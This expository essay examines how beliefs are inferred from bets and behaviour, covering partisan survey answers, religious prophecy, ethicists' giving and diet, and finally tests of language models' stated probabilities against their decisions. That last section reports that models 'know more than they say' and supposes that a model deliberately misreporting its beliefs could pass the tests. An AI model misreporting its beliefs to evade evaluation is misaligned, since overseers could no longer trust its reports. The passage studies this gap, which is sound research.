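His solution was to measure a person's wants first. Suppose a woman prefers one prize to another but does not mind which she wins if a coin lands heads and which if it lands tails. Her degree of belief that the coin will land heads is then one half. If she finds $40 for certain exactly as good as a toss of that coin for $100 or nothing, $40 is worth half as much to her as $100. If she also finds $40 for certain exactly as good as a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, her degree of belief in rain is one half. Dividing the dollar amounts would have given 0.4.

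Experimenters seldom go to this trouble. Many ask for a probability and pay according to a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a payment. A common one pays

payment = $10 × (1 - error²)

where the error is the distance between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 could then expect these payments:

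| Probability she states | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.7 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 0.9 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

She does best by stating what she believes. Some other formulas would reward her for exaggerating. If the experimenter paid her $10 times the probability she gave to whatever happened, her best answer would be 1.0, because she thinks rain is more likely than not, and so every increase in her stated chance of rain would raise her expected payment.

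Risk aversion distorts the answers by moving them towards 0.5, where a person gets the same amount whatever the weather. If her satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, her best answer is about 0.65 when she believes the probability is 0.7. Ordinary bets can mislead more. A man with a similar attitude to risk who has only $100 should stake all of it at even odds only if he is at least 71% confident of winning. If he is 65% confident and refuses, an observer might wrongly conclude that he expected to lose.

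Experimenters can avoid this problem by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize. Someone who wants the prize should make her chance of winning as high as possible, however much she dislikes risk.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was president from 1981 to 1989. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said that it had improved since 1980, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. Many political scientists have taken such gaps to mean that partisans hold different beliefs about the facts. But survey respondents lose no money by giving a wrong answer, so a Democrat may have said that unemployment was worse just to complain about Reagan.

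Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, call this cheerleading. In their model, a person gets some satisfaction from giving a true answer and some from giving one that helps her party. Suppose a Democrat thinks the answer that helps her party has a 0.3 chance of being correct and the other answer has a 0.7 chance. If giving a true answer is worth 1 to her and cheering is worth c, the party's answer is worth 0.3 + c and the other is worth 0.7, so she will cheer if c is above 0.4. If she is also paid for being right, and the payment is worth as much to her as the satisfaction of giving a true answer, the two answers are worth 0.6 + c and 1.4, and she will cheer only if c is above 0.8.

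If she has no idea which answer is right, each has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and payment raises their value equally. Even a slight pleasure in cheering then decides which answer she gives, however large the payment. Bullock and colleagues realised that paying for correct answers would therefore not stop people from cheering when they knew they were ignorant. Such people would need a reward for admitting that they didn't know.

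Their first experiment, in October 2008, involved 419 Democrats and Republicans. Each had 20 seconds per question, to discourage them from looking up the answers. Half received an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. Bullock and colleagues valued each entry at about 17 cents. The second experiment, in 2012, involved 795 partisans recruited online. Some received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. Others could also choose "don't know" and receive between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer.

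Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran similar experiments on national samples in 2004 and 2008, paying $1 and then $2 for each correct answer on topics such as unemployment, the national debt and health insurance. They counted errors that made the respondent's party look better and subtracted those that made it look worse. The two teams measured the gap differently, so this table shows how each gap changed but not which was largest.

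| Experiment | No payment for accuracy | Payment for correct answers | Payment for correct and "don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 (gap between parties, % of scale) | 11.8 | 5.3 | not tried |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 (same measure) | 14.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 (surplus of flattering errors, percentage points) | 12.9 | 8.1 | not tried |
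| Prior and colleagues, 2008 (same measure) | 9.9 | 3.8 | not tried |

When Bullock and colleagues paid people for correct answers, the gaps between Democrats' and Republicans' answers fell by 55% and 60%. The drop was about 80% when they also paid for "don't know". On the change in unemployment under George W. Bush, the average gap without payment would be a difference of about 0.9 percentage points between the two parties' answers. With both kinds of payment, it would be about 0.2 points.

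The meaning of the 80% figure depends on whether "don't know" means that someone has no belief. About 48% of answers in that group were "don't know", and the researchers scored these identically for Democrats and Republicans. If the people who chose "don't know" had otherwise been as divided as everyone else, this scoring alone would have reduced the gap from 5.8 to about 3.0, almost as far as it fell. People could answer by placing a marker that covered a fifth of the scale, so a random guess would be right about one time in five. Yet 46% of answers were "don't know" even when it paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer. Bullock and colleagues infer that these people had almost no idea of the truth, but a cautious person with a weak, sincere opinion might also prefer the certain payment.

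In the version published under the same title, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also emphasise that Americans often recognise how little they know about politics. On this reading, many partisans who gave opposite answers had no settled belief about the number they were asked for.

### Cheering, guessing or thinking harder

Besides cheerleading and ignorance, another possible explanation is that people sincerely infer facts from their political views. A Democrat who has never seen the unemployment rate may reason that Bush is a bad president, so unemployment must be high, and believe her answer. If she could earn $2, she might think for longer, remember the "help wanted" signs on her street and give a lower figure. The money would then have changed her belief during the survey instead of revealing one she had been hiding.

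Prior and colleagues' 2008 experiment gives this explanation some support. They told another group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important for the research. This reduced the surplus of flattering errors from 9.9 to 3.4 points, about as much as paying $2 an answer did. If people gave flattering answers because doing so cost them nothing, money should have worked better than a request. But the request could also have made lying feel worse, and the samples were too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two methods.

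*Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz, concluded that researchers could not yet say precisely what caused the gaps. The cause matters for elections. If voters are only pretending in surveys, they may still judge a government on the true state of the economy. But if they reach convenient conclusions unless someone rewards them for thinking harder, they may do the same when they vote, since nobody pays voters to be accurate.

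Photographs of two crowds provided a clearer test. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary said that the audience had been the largest ever to see an inauguration. Within days, Schaffner and Luks showed 1,388 American adults unlabeled photographs of Trump's crowd and the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). They asked half the sample which photograph was from which event and the other half which photograph had more people.

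When asked to match the photographs to the events, 41% of Trump voters answered incorrectly, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton voters. Many of the Trump voters may have sincerely guessed that he had drawn the bigger crowd. Such a guess can't explain wrong answers to the other question, which anyone could answer by looking at the photographs. On that question, 15% of Trump voters picked the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters.

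Some of the 15% surely knew that they were giving a false answer. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, found a weaker version of the same pattern more than two years after the inauguration. But 85% of Trump voters answered correctly in the original survey. The results show that some people cheer, but not how many do so on harder questions. In Bullock and colleagues' model, cheering takes the most enthusiasm when the truth is obvious, so more people might cheer on a question about unemployment. On the other hand, the photograph question may have drawn unusually many cheerers because it was asked two days after the president's spokesman had made the answer a test of loyalty, which rarely happens with questions about unemployment.

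### What later experiments found

Later research suggests that the early experiments overstated how much of the partisan gap is insincere. In pooled data from 44 American studies, available by 2026, payments for correct answers reduce partisan bias by about a third on average. When other methods are included, such as appeals to be honest, the reduction is about a quarter, from 19% of the scale to 14%. The methods did not clearly work better on strong partisans than on weak ones, although strong partisans should enjoy cheering more and be more tempted by convenient guesses.

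Offering money also creates problems. People may look up the answer, which is why both teams set time limits. They may also give the answer they think the researcher believes. A man who is sure the government fakes its unemployment figures can write down the official figure, collect his $2 and still think it is false. A bet measures belief only if both sides accept the same way of deciding who won.

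People can't look up the answer to a question about the future. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an experiment that the political scientist Matthew Graham ran in April and May 2025. After Trump won the presidency again, Republicans had become much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. Graham asked over 2,800 people to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, and offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction.

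Without payment, Republicans were more optimistic by 0.44 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary from person to person.) With payment, the gap was 0.38, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance. People tried harder when they were paid, taking longer and looking up more information, but the reasons they wrote down barely changed. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, but acknowledged that the study could have missed a small effect of payment.

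Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, have produced similar results on a more inflammatory subject. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from CCPP, a research centre at Northwestern University, describes eight waves of interviews that Garrett, Bond and Nisbet conducted during and after the 2020 presidential election. They concluded that people who said they believed false claims about the election generally did.

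The subject of a question seems to matter too. Using daily Gallup surveys, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that political loyalty affected answers about the state of society more than answers about people's own finances. People know whether they can pay their rent, and neither party gains much from their saying so. They know less about national statistics and have more reason to take sides when asked about them.

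### Five dollars before the end of the world

Harold Camping, a preacher who ran the American network Family Radio, announced that God would take true believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the universe five months later. He had calculated the date from the Bible. By his reckoning it fell 722,500 days after the crucifixion, and 722,500 is the square of 5 × 10 × 17, numbers he took to stand for atonement, completeness and heaven. His followers put up billboards and handed out leaflets. Observers could reasonably wonder whether these followers really expected to be in heaven by the end of the month.

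An ordinary bet could not test whether Camping's followers believed the world was about to end, because a follower who won would have no time or reason to collect. But someone who expects the world to end should want money beforehand and consider later money worthless. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, used this to test the followers shortly before the predicted date. They offered choices between real payments of $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after that date.

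Almost all of the followers took the $5, even when they could have had $500 by waiting. The researchers also offered the choices to Seventh-day Adventists, members of a church that grew out of a failed prediction of Christ's return in 1844. Adventists still expect him to return but do not set a date. They were generally willing to wait for much smaller sums.

The size of the sums indicates how confident the followers were. If q is a follower's degree of belief that she will still be here to spend the money, then, ignoring ordinary impatience, waiting is worth 500 × q dollars to her on average. She should therefore take the $5 only if q is below 0.01. Someone who privately thought the prophecy had an even chance of being wrong would be giving up $245 on average to keep up appearances. By comparison, the partisans in Bullock and colleagues' study changed their answers for about 17 cents.

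A person might also take $5 now because she needs cash or doubts that a stranger would pay her in a month, but the Adventists had the same reasons and most of them waited. Camping's followers could still have trusted the researchers less than the Adventists did, and the experiment involved only a few dozen people.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest a subtler reason by comparing faith to Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a doubter should try to believe in God, since the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. A follower who thought heaven was only for the faithful might have refused the $500 because accepting it would feel like a betrayal. Her refusal would then show how much she wanted to believe, and she might have been less than 99% confident. Even so, she would have had to take the prophecy seriously enough to fear losing her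 place in heaven, a fear that someone only pretending for the sake of her friends would not have had.

The followers were also unusually committed. Most people who heard Camping on the radio did not join the campaign, and anyone with serious doubts had probably left before the researchers arrived. The partisans came from general surveys that included people who rarely thought about politics. The contrast between $5 and 17 cents therefore does not show that religious beliefs are generally more sincere than political ones. If casual listeners of Family Radio had been offered similar choices, most of them might have waited for the $500.

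### Religious credence and factual belief

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that many religious people do not believe their doctrines the way they believe there is milk in the fridge. He introduced the idea in a 2014 paper and developed it in *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023). In his sense, a factual belief guides a person's behaviour in every setting, limits what she infers even while she is imagining something else, and gives way to contrary evidence. A child who pretends that a stick is a sword still factually believes it is a stick, and won't try to cut bread with it. Van Leeuwen calls the usual religious attitude credence. Like the child's pretence, it guides people mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and leaves their factual beliefs in place. Unlike pretence, it also helps define who they are and which group they belong to.

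In a 2008 study, Astuti and Harris asked Vezo villagers in Madagascar what a dead man could still do, such as hear or remember his family. Villagers who heard a story about his tomb were more likely to say that his mind lived on than those who heard a story about his corpse. If they simply believed that the dead can hear, it is hard to see why the story should have mattered. However, the stories may have made them picture the dead man differently, as LaPiere's letter probably made hotel owners picture different guests.

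Camping's followers do not fit the description of credence well. The prophecy guided their choices even when they were choosing between sums of money from a researcher rather than praying. They also treated the date as the result of a calculation. But Van Leeuwen distinguishes between attitudes rather than topics, and he accepts that some people hold religious claims as factual beliefs, so he can say that these followers did.

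That answer is consistent, but if everyone who acts on a doctrine outside church counts as a factual believer, no example of sacrifice for a doctrine can count against the theory. That leaves only the claim that most religious people are not like this. The Adventists can't help test that claim, because their beliefs gave them no reason to refuse the later money.

Boudry and Coyne objected in 2016 that many believers act on doctrine even when the consequences are terrible. In 1998, Asser and Swan described 172 American children who had died after their parents relied on faith healing and withheld medical care. They judged that 140 of the children would have had a better than 90% chance of surviving with treatment. These parents acted on doctrine outside worship, when deciding what to do about a fever or a burst appendix. Van Leeuwen can call them exceptional too, and most religious parents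 do call a doctor. But parents who call a doctor may still sincerely believe that God heals the sick, since many Christians think he often does so through medicine.

Neil Levy replied in 2017 that ordinary factual beliefs also depend on the setting. Ben, for example, knows that the bridge is closed but drives to it anyway. This weakens the Madagascan evidence, because a change of setting can affect how people act on any belief. Factual belief and religious credence could still differ in degree. Ben turns round as soon as he sees the barrier, whereas some of Camping's followers, after the date had passed, accepted his explanation that an invisible spiritual judgement had taken place. Before 21 May they had acted as though the prophecy were a plain fact, but afterwards some of them protected it from evidence, as Van Leeuwen expects of credence.

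### Beliefs that ask nothing of the believer

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a similar argument about rumours and conspiracy theories. He borrows the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between intuitive beliefs, which people use freely in reasoning and acting, and reflective beliefs, which they may hold confidently but keep mostly apart from the rest of their thinking. Mercier argues that many absurd beliefs are reflective, and so do less harm than one might fear.

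In 2016 a rumour spread that senior Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Polls suggested that millions of Americans found it at least somewhat credible. One man went to the restaurant with a rifle to free the children and found it had no basement. Hardly anyone else acted similarly, and Mercier notes that one believer instead left the restaurant a one-star review. If these people had thought a neighbour was holding a child prisoner, they would at least have called the police repeatedly.

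Doing nothing is strong evidence that a person doesn't hold this belief, as it is when someone ignores a smoke alarm. But a man who thinks the unemployment rate is 9% when it is 5% has nothing in particular to do about it, so an observer can learn little from his inaction about how sincerely he believes it.

Mercier claims only that many professed beliefs have few consequences, so Camping's followers and the parents who let their children die do not refute him. But these cases show that an outsider cannot identify the harmless beliefs by how absurd they sound. Mercier and Sacha Altay argued in 2022 that even when a false belief accompanies harmful behaviour, people often already wanted to behave that way and adopted the belief to justify it. Someone who is afraid of needles may welcome a rumour that vaccines are dangerous. This explanation is weaker for a person who turns down $500 and takes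 $5 instead, since few people want the smaller sum for its own sake.

In principle, researchers could test belief in a rumour about a restaurant as Augenblick and colleagues tested belief in the prophecy. They might offer people who repeat the rumour $5 now or $500 if the police found children there within a year. Believers should wait for the $500. But a believer who thought the police were protecting the abusers would take the $5, as a sceptic would, so researchers couldn't tell from his choice whether he believed the rumour. Camping's prophecy was easier to test because it named a day and an event that nobody could cover up.

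## Charitable giving and meat eating among ethics professors

Nobody can settle a bet on whether well-off people have a duty to give to the poor, because there is no agreed way to decide who won. To find out whether someone believes in this duty, an observer has to compare what she says with what she does. Ethics professors are useful to study because they think about such duties for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared them with other philosophers and with professors in other fields.

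### What the professors said and did

In early 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to professors in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questionnaire first asked respondents to rate how morally good or bad various acts were on a nine-point scale, and then asked about their own behaviour. On some topics the researchers also observed behaviour directly, by checking voting records and a membership list and by sending professors emails that appeared to come from students.

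The manuscript version, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives these figures for charity and for eating the meat of mammals:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say giving 10% of income is morally good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Do not think a typical professor should give | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give* | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
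| Share of own income given in 2008* | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Say regularly eating meat is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Eat no meat | 27% | 20% | 13% |

*Average, leaving out people who answered zero.

Ethicists set the highest standard for charitable giving but reported giving about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy. They were three times as likely as those professors to condemn eating meat, yet 37% of them had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 45% of those professors. That difference could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as about 18 points, and ethicists were twice as likely to say they ate no meat at all. Across all the professors, 27% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 47% of the rest. The study therefore shows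 that strict views make less difference to what people eat than one might expect, not that they make none.

Some of these reports are probably too flattering. Among people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, when at most one in seven (14%) should have. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% replied to all three test emails, though some professors later said they had not been counting emails from students they didn't know. Because of these discrepancies, Schwitzgebel and Rust put more trust in questions about a specific recent occasion. They had no such question about charity, so the giving figures depend on professors' estimates for a whole year.

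The survey included one direct test of charity. Half the questionnaires promised a $10 donation to a charity of the respondent's choice if the professor returned the form. Among ethicists, the response rate was 59% with or without the promise. Among other philosophers, it was 67% with the promise and 59% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among other professors, it was 55% and 52%. About 170 ethicists received each version, so the test could have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. Professors who give away thousands of dollars a year might also consider $10 too little to matter.

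The correlation between professors' moral views and their giving depended heavily on how the moral question was worded. How good they thought it was to give 10% did not correlate with how much they gave. A person can admire a large gift without thinking she is obliged to make one. How much they thought a typical professor should give did correlate with their own giving, at 0.62 for professors outside philosophy, 0.46 for philosophers who were not ethicists, and 0.33 for ethicists.

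On voting, ethicists' views matched their conduct most closely. The correlation between how good they thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. But the three groups voted equally often. Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest, as the simplest explanation, that ethicists had adjusted their opinion of voting to fit their habits. If so, a close match between words and conduct does not always mean that the belief came first.

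### Calling giving a duty and giving little

Suppose an ethicist tells her students that people like her have a duty to give away a tenth of their income, but she gives 1%. Her failure to give a tenth is weak evidence that she doesn't believe in the duty, since most people who believed in it would find giving that much hard. The gap has at least four possible explanations, which imply different things about what she believes.

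She may not believe in the duty. Perhaps she repeats the conclusion of a famous argument because she can't find the mistake in it, but has never thought it applied to her own money.

An ethicist who gives little may believe she has a duty to give more but be weak-willed. In an influential account from 1970, the philosopher Donald Davidson said that a person acts with weakness of will when she intentionally does one thing while judging that, all things considered, something else she could do would be better. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone does this. R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that someone who sincerely accepts that she ought to do something will do it if she can. If Hare was right, an ethicist who doesn't give more when she easily could does not sincerely accept the duty. But people break diets and miss deadlines while insisting, apparently sincerely, that they are making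 a mistake. Hare could reply that they are psychologically unable to do better, but that is hard to believe of someone who only has to fill in a form to donate.

She may instead believe in the duty but care more about other things, such as a bigger house. She thinks giving so little is wrong and has decided to do it anyway, so unlike the weak-willed person, she is not acting against her overall judgment. One version of this explanation is that people aim to behave about as well as those around them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior*, point out that if ethicists aim to match their colleagues' behavior, their conduct will stay the same even as their opinions become stricter.

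Finally, she may believe in a smaller duty than her words suggest. When she says "people should give a tenth", she may mean only people who have paid off their mortgage, or she may think everyone should give something and a tenth would be ideal.

Other evidence could help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Guilt | Excuses | Planning | Reaction to a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
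| She does not believe in the duty | Embarrassed only if others find out | Makes them only to other people | None | Gives only if someone is watching |
| She is weak-willed | Feels guilty in private | Does not accept her own excuses | Sets up a monthly payment or asks a friend to check on her | Often gives |
| She cares more about other things | Feels some guilt but would choose the same again | Makes few, and may admit to being selfish | None | Gives little, unless her colleagues give more |
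| She believes in a smaller duty | Feels none after giving her 1% | Would accept the same reasons from others | Plans to give the 1% | Says she has done her share |

None of these signs is conclusive. Someone who has left a strict church may still feel guilty about working on a Sunday, though she no longer thinks it wrong. Planning is probably the most useful sign, because people can plan when they are not tempted. If a university offers to deduct a tenth of a professor's salary for charity starting next year and she calmly declines, weakness of will is a poor explanation for her not giving. It is a much better explanation if she signs up and then cancels the first payment.

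It would also help to ask the professor more precise questions, such as whether it is wrong for her, with her present salary and mortgage, to give only 1% of her income this year. If she says no, she believes in a smaller duty than the one she teaches. If she says yes and shrugs, she probably cares more about other things or doesn't quite believe what she is saying.

### What a gift shows

Inferring someone's beliefs from a donation can be just as hard. A man who gives $5 to a collector at his door may think he has a duty to help, but he may also enjoy giving, want his neighbours to think well of him or hate saying no.

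DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated people who like to give from people who dislike refusing. Their collectors went door to door for two charities, one of them a respected local children's hospital. Some households had no warning. Others found a doorknob flyer giving the time of the visit, so they could choose to be in or out. A third group received a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. The three groups contained 3,166, 3,432 and 1,070 households, according to the study's registry entry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*.

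DellaVigna and colleagues reported that the flyer reduced the share of people who opened the door by 10% to 25%. If people mainly enjoyed giving, the warning should have made them more likely to be at home. The flyer with a box reduced giving by 30%, and most of the lost gifts were under $10. In the published version, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing a collector felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was in the same state and $1.40 if it was not. Someone who would prefer to give nothing may therefore give $3 because refusing would feel worse. A $50 gift is much harder to explain this way, and most of the giving continued even when people could easily avoid it.

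The researchers wrote on Oxford University Press's blog (2012) that they expected similar pressure in telephone appeals and at charity banquets, but less in appeals by post. If someone posts a cheque without being asked, that is even better evidence that they wanted to give.

A public gift can also improve the giver's reputation, and people seem to allow for this when they judge donors. In one experiment in *Maimonides' Ladder*, people disapproved of donors who revealed their identity, and even a gift a hundred times as large did not make up for it. Some suspicion is reasonable, since someone who doesn't care about the poor may still want his name on a building, but people may take it too far. A named donor who gives $10,000 makes a larger sacrifice than an anonymous donor who gives $100, and not everyone would pay that much for admiration.

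Even an anonymous donor may give mainly for the pleasure of giving, which economists call "warm glow". One test is to tell a donor who plans to fund a child's operation that someone else has just paid for it. She will be disappointed if she wanted the pleasure of paying for it herself, but if she wanted the child to have the operation, she may look for another child who needs help. A donor who compares what different charities achieve before choosing one also shows some concern for results, because a small gift to any appealing cause would usually provide the glow.

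A large gift that is anonymous, unprompted and well informed is good evidence that the donor believes her money will help and wants it to, but weaker evidence that she believes she has a duty to give. She may give a great deal to strangers out of kindness and still consider it optional, like bringing soup to a sick neighbour. Belief in a duty is more likely to show when she would rather keep the money but gives it anyway, or when she thinks that equally rich friends who give nothing are doing wrong.

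### Do arguments change what people give?

If believing in a duty to give makes people give more, convincing them of that duty should raise their giving. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May tested this online in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022). Participants read a philosophical argument, a story about a child whom a charity had helped, both, or a neutral text. They then learned that they had a 10% chance of winning $10 and chose how much they would give to charity if they won.

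*Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes an early version of the experiment in which the neutral text came from a physics textbook. People who read that text gave about $4, as did people who read an argument concluding that they had "a moral duty to donate". Those who read about Mamtha, a girl whose family escaped slavery in a sand mine, gave about $1 more. The argument did not improve people's stated attitudes to giving either. It seems not to have persuaded them, so the result is weak evidence about whether people act on a duty once they accept it.

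Other arguments did better. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Schwitzgebel, Brodie and colleagues tested five promising ones on 2,161 people. Readers gave about $1 more than people who had read a neutral text, and expressed more favourable attitudes to giving. *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 90 arguments. Readers gave $3.22 when the argument appealed to their own interests and $3.49 when it did not. The appeal to self-interest may not have caused this difference, because the arguments also varied in many other ways.

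In these experiments, attitudes and giving changed together, but the test of conduct was easy. Participants had a 10% chance of winning, so promising an extra dollar cost them ten cents on average, and they made the promise straight after reading the argument. A philosophy teacher commenting on Schwitzgebel's post said that several students had started giving after reading Peter Singer's argument for a demanding duty to the poor, but that those the teacher followed up with had stopped after the semester ended. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) still described the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

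### Students who studied the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel and colleagues used a harder test, checking what food and drink students bought on campus over several weeks. Students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, read and discussed either an argument against eating factory-farmed meat or Singer's argument for giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group said that eating such meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

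Campus receipts also showed a change. Before the discussions, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Singer and Cokelet had expected a fall, but Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, based on his results with ethics professors.

The charity lesson may have backfired. Students who had studied it were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the criticism, or may only then have realised how much Singer was asking, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. Someone who agreed in general that the rich should give more might accept only a smaller duty after working out what it would cost her.

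Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer found a similar effect in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of their purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23%. The meat share hardly changed among students not taking the classes. But only 113 of the philosophy students had usable receipts.

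In both studies, students' opinions about the ethics of eating meat poorly predicted what they bought. In the second, meat made up 20% of purchases by students who called it unethical and 26% by the others. The class may therefore have affected what some students bought without changing their moral beliefs. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a student who already thought meat was wrong might have made a definite plan to choose the vegetarian dish the next day, while another student might just have found ham less appetising.

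Answers to the second study's questionnaire may help explain why students who condemned meat kept buying it. After the class, 54% called eating meat unethical, but only 42% agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate it, and 34% said they would give it up for at least the next month or eat it at most once a week. More than a third of the students who called it unethical therefore made no such commitment. Since they had not resolved to stop or cut back, many of them may have kept buying meat because they cared more about convenience or taste, or because they thought eating it was only a minor wrong.

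Weakness of will better explains the behavior of some who did commit themselves. Meat still made up 32% of their purchases of at least $4.99, although they had allowed themselves one lapse a week and may not have thought all the meat on campus came from factory farms.

At the end of the discussion, the teaching assistants also invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Among the students who later called such meat unethical, 185 of 296 said they had pledged, compared with 63 of the 252 others. About three-quarters of those who pledged said they had kept the pledge. Many students who thought meat was wrong were evidently willing to act on that view when asked to do something easy and specific. Their classmates may also have influenced them. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another, and in one room, before the teaching assistant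 had left, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge.

The effect may also fade. In a 2020 study at Occidental College, Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% of the students' purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to about its earlier level by the end of the academic year. Asking the students their opinions again then would have helped to show whether they had gone back to their old views or had kept the new ones but stopped acting on them.

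## Language models' stated probabilities and their decisions

Asking a student what she thinks about eating meat may change what she orders for lunch, because she wants to act consistently with what she just said. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by asking for a model's opinion in one conversation and its decision in another, because a prompt affects only its own conversation.

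### Words and deeds made of text

In these experiments, the model's verbal report is usually a probability, such as a 30% chance that a patient has kidney disease. Its conduct is an output that picks one of several options, such as a bet, a diagnosis, a vote to throw a player out of a game or a refusal to answer. Nobody acted on these choices.

A model has less at stake in its decisions than people have in most of their conduct. An ethics professor who gives away a tenth of her income has less to spend, but a model that loses points in a prompt does not obviously lose anything it wants. Researchers have no reliable way to offer a model a payment it would value, so they cannot simply measure its beliefs with bets, as they do with people. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that do not require knowing what the model wants.

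### When decisions contain more information than the report

The first test is whether a model's stated probability includes all the relevant information reflected in its decisions. Suppose a model reads the records of 100 patients and gives each patient a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. The disease is present in 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60. Since 30 of the 100 have it, the stated probability is right on average. But the decisions separated patients with a 60% risk from patients with a 10% risk, so something in the records affected the diagnoses without affecting the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues write that such models must "know more than they say".

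The model's preferences can't explain this result. A cautious model might diagnose 80 patients and a reckless one 10, but if each had only the 30% probability to base its decisions on, the patients it diagnosed would be ill no more often than the rest.

The size of the discrepancy is how much the decisions improve a forecast. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 60% for the diagnosed patients and 10% for the others reduces the error by 29%, to 0.15.

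The second test checks whether decisions shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With only two options, a model should diagnose the disease more often at 60% than at 30%. Yamin and colleagues also let models decline to make a diagnosis, which a sensible doctor might do most often in the middle of the range. They therefore checked whether any set of values for the three options would make the model's choices move consistently, as the probability rose, towards the options worth more if the patient is ill. If no such values exist, the stated probability can't be guiding the choices.

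They applied both tests to four medical tasks. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real patient data, and the other two used a paediatric expert's models of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and every language model received each case five times. The table shows how much adding the language model's decision reduced the error of a forecast based on its stated probability.

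| Task | GPT-5, most reasoning | GPT-5, least reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10% | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Crying | 7% | 6% | -3% | 11% |
| Fever | 2% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 1% | 0% | 0% | about 30% |

A negative figure means that the decision made the forecast slightly worse. In all 16 combinations, a more sensitive statistical test found some extra information in the decisions, so no model passed completely. The discrepancies are small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues conclude, but in the heart disease task the decisions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 contained a good deal of information that their stated probabilities left out.

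The models did better on the second test. Their decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to do so in only one, Llama on fever. The other six results were consistent with a steady shift but did not establish one.

Passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass. A model can also do fairly well on these tests while its probabilities contradict one another. For example, a patient's risk should equal the average of her risks with and without another symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. All the models departed from this rule more than a simple statistical program did, and none was consistently the best.

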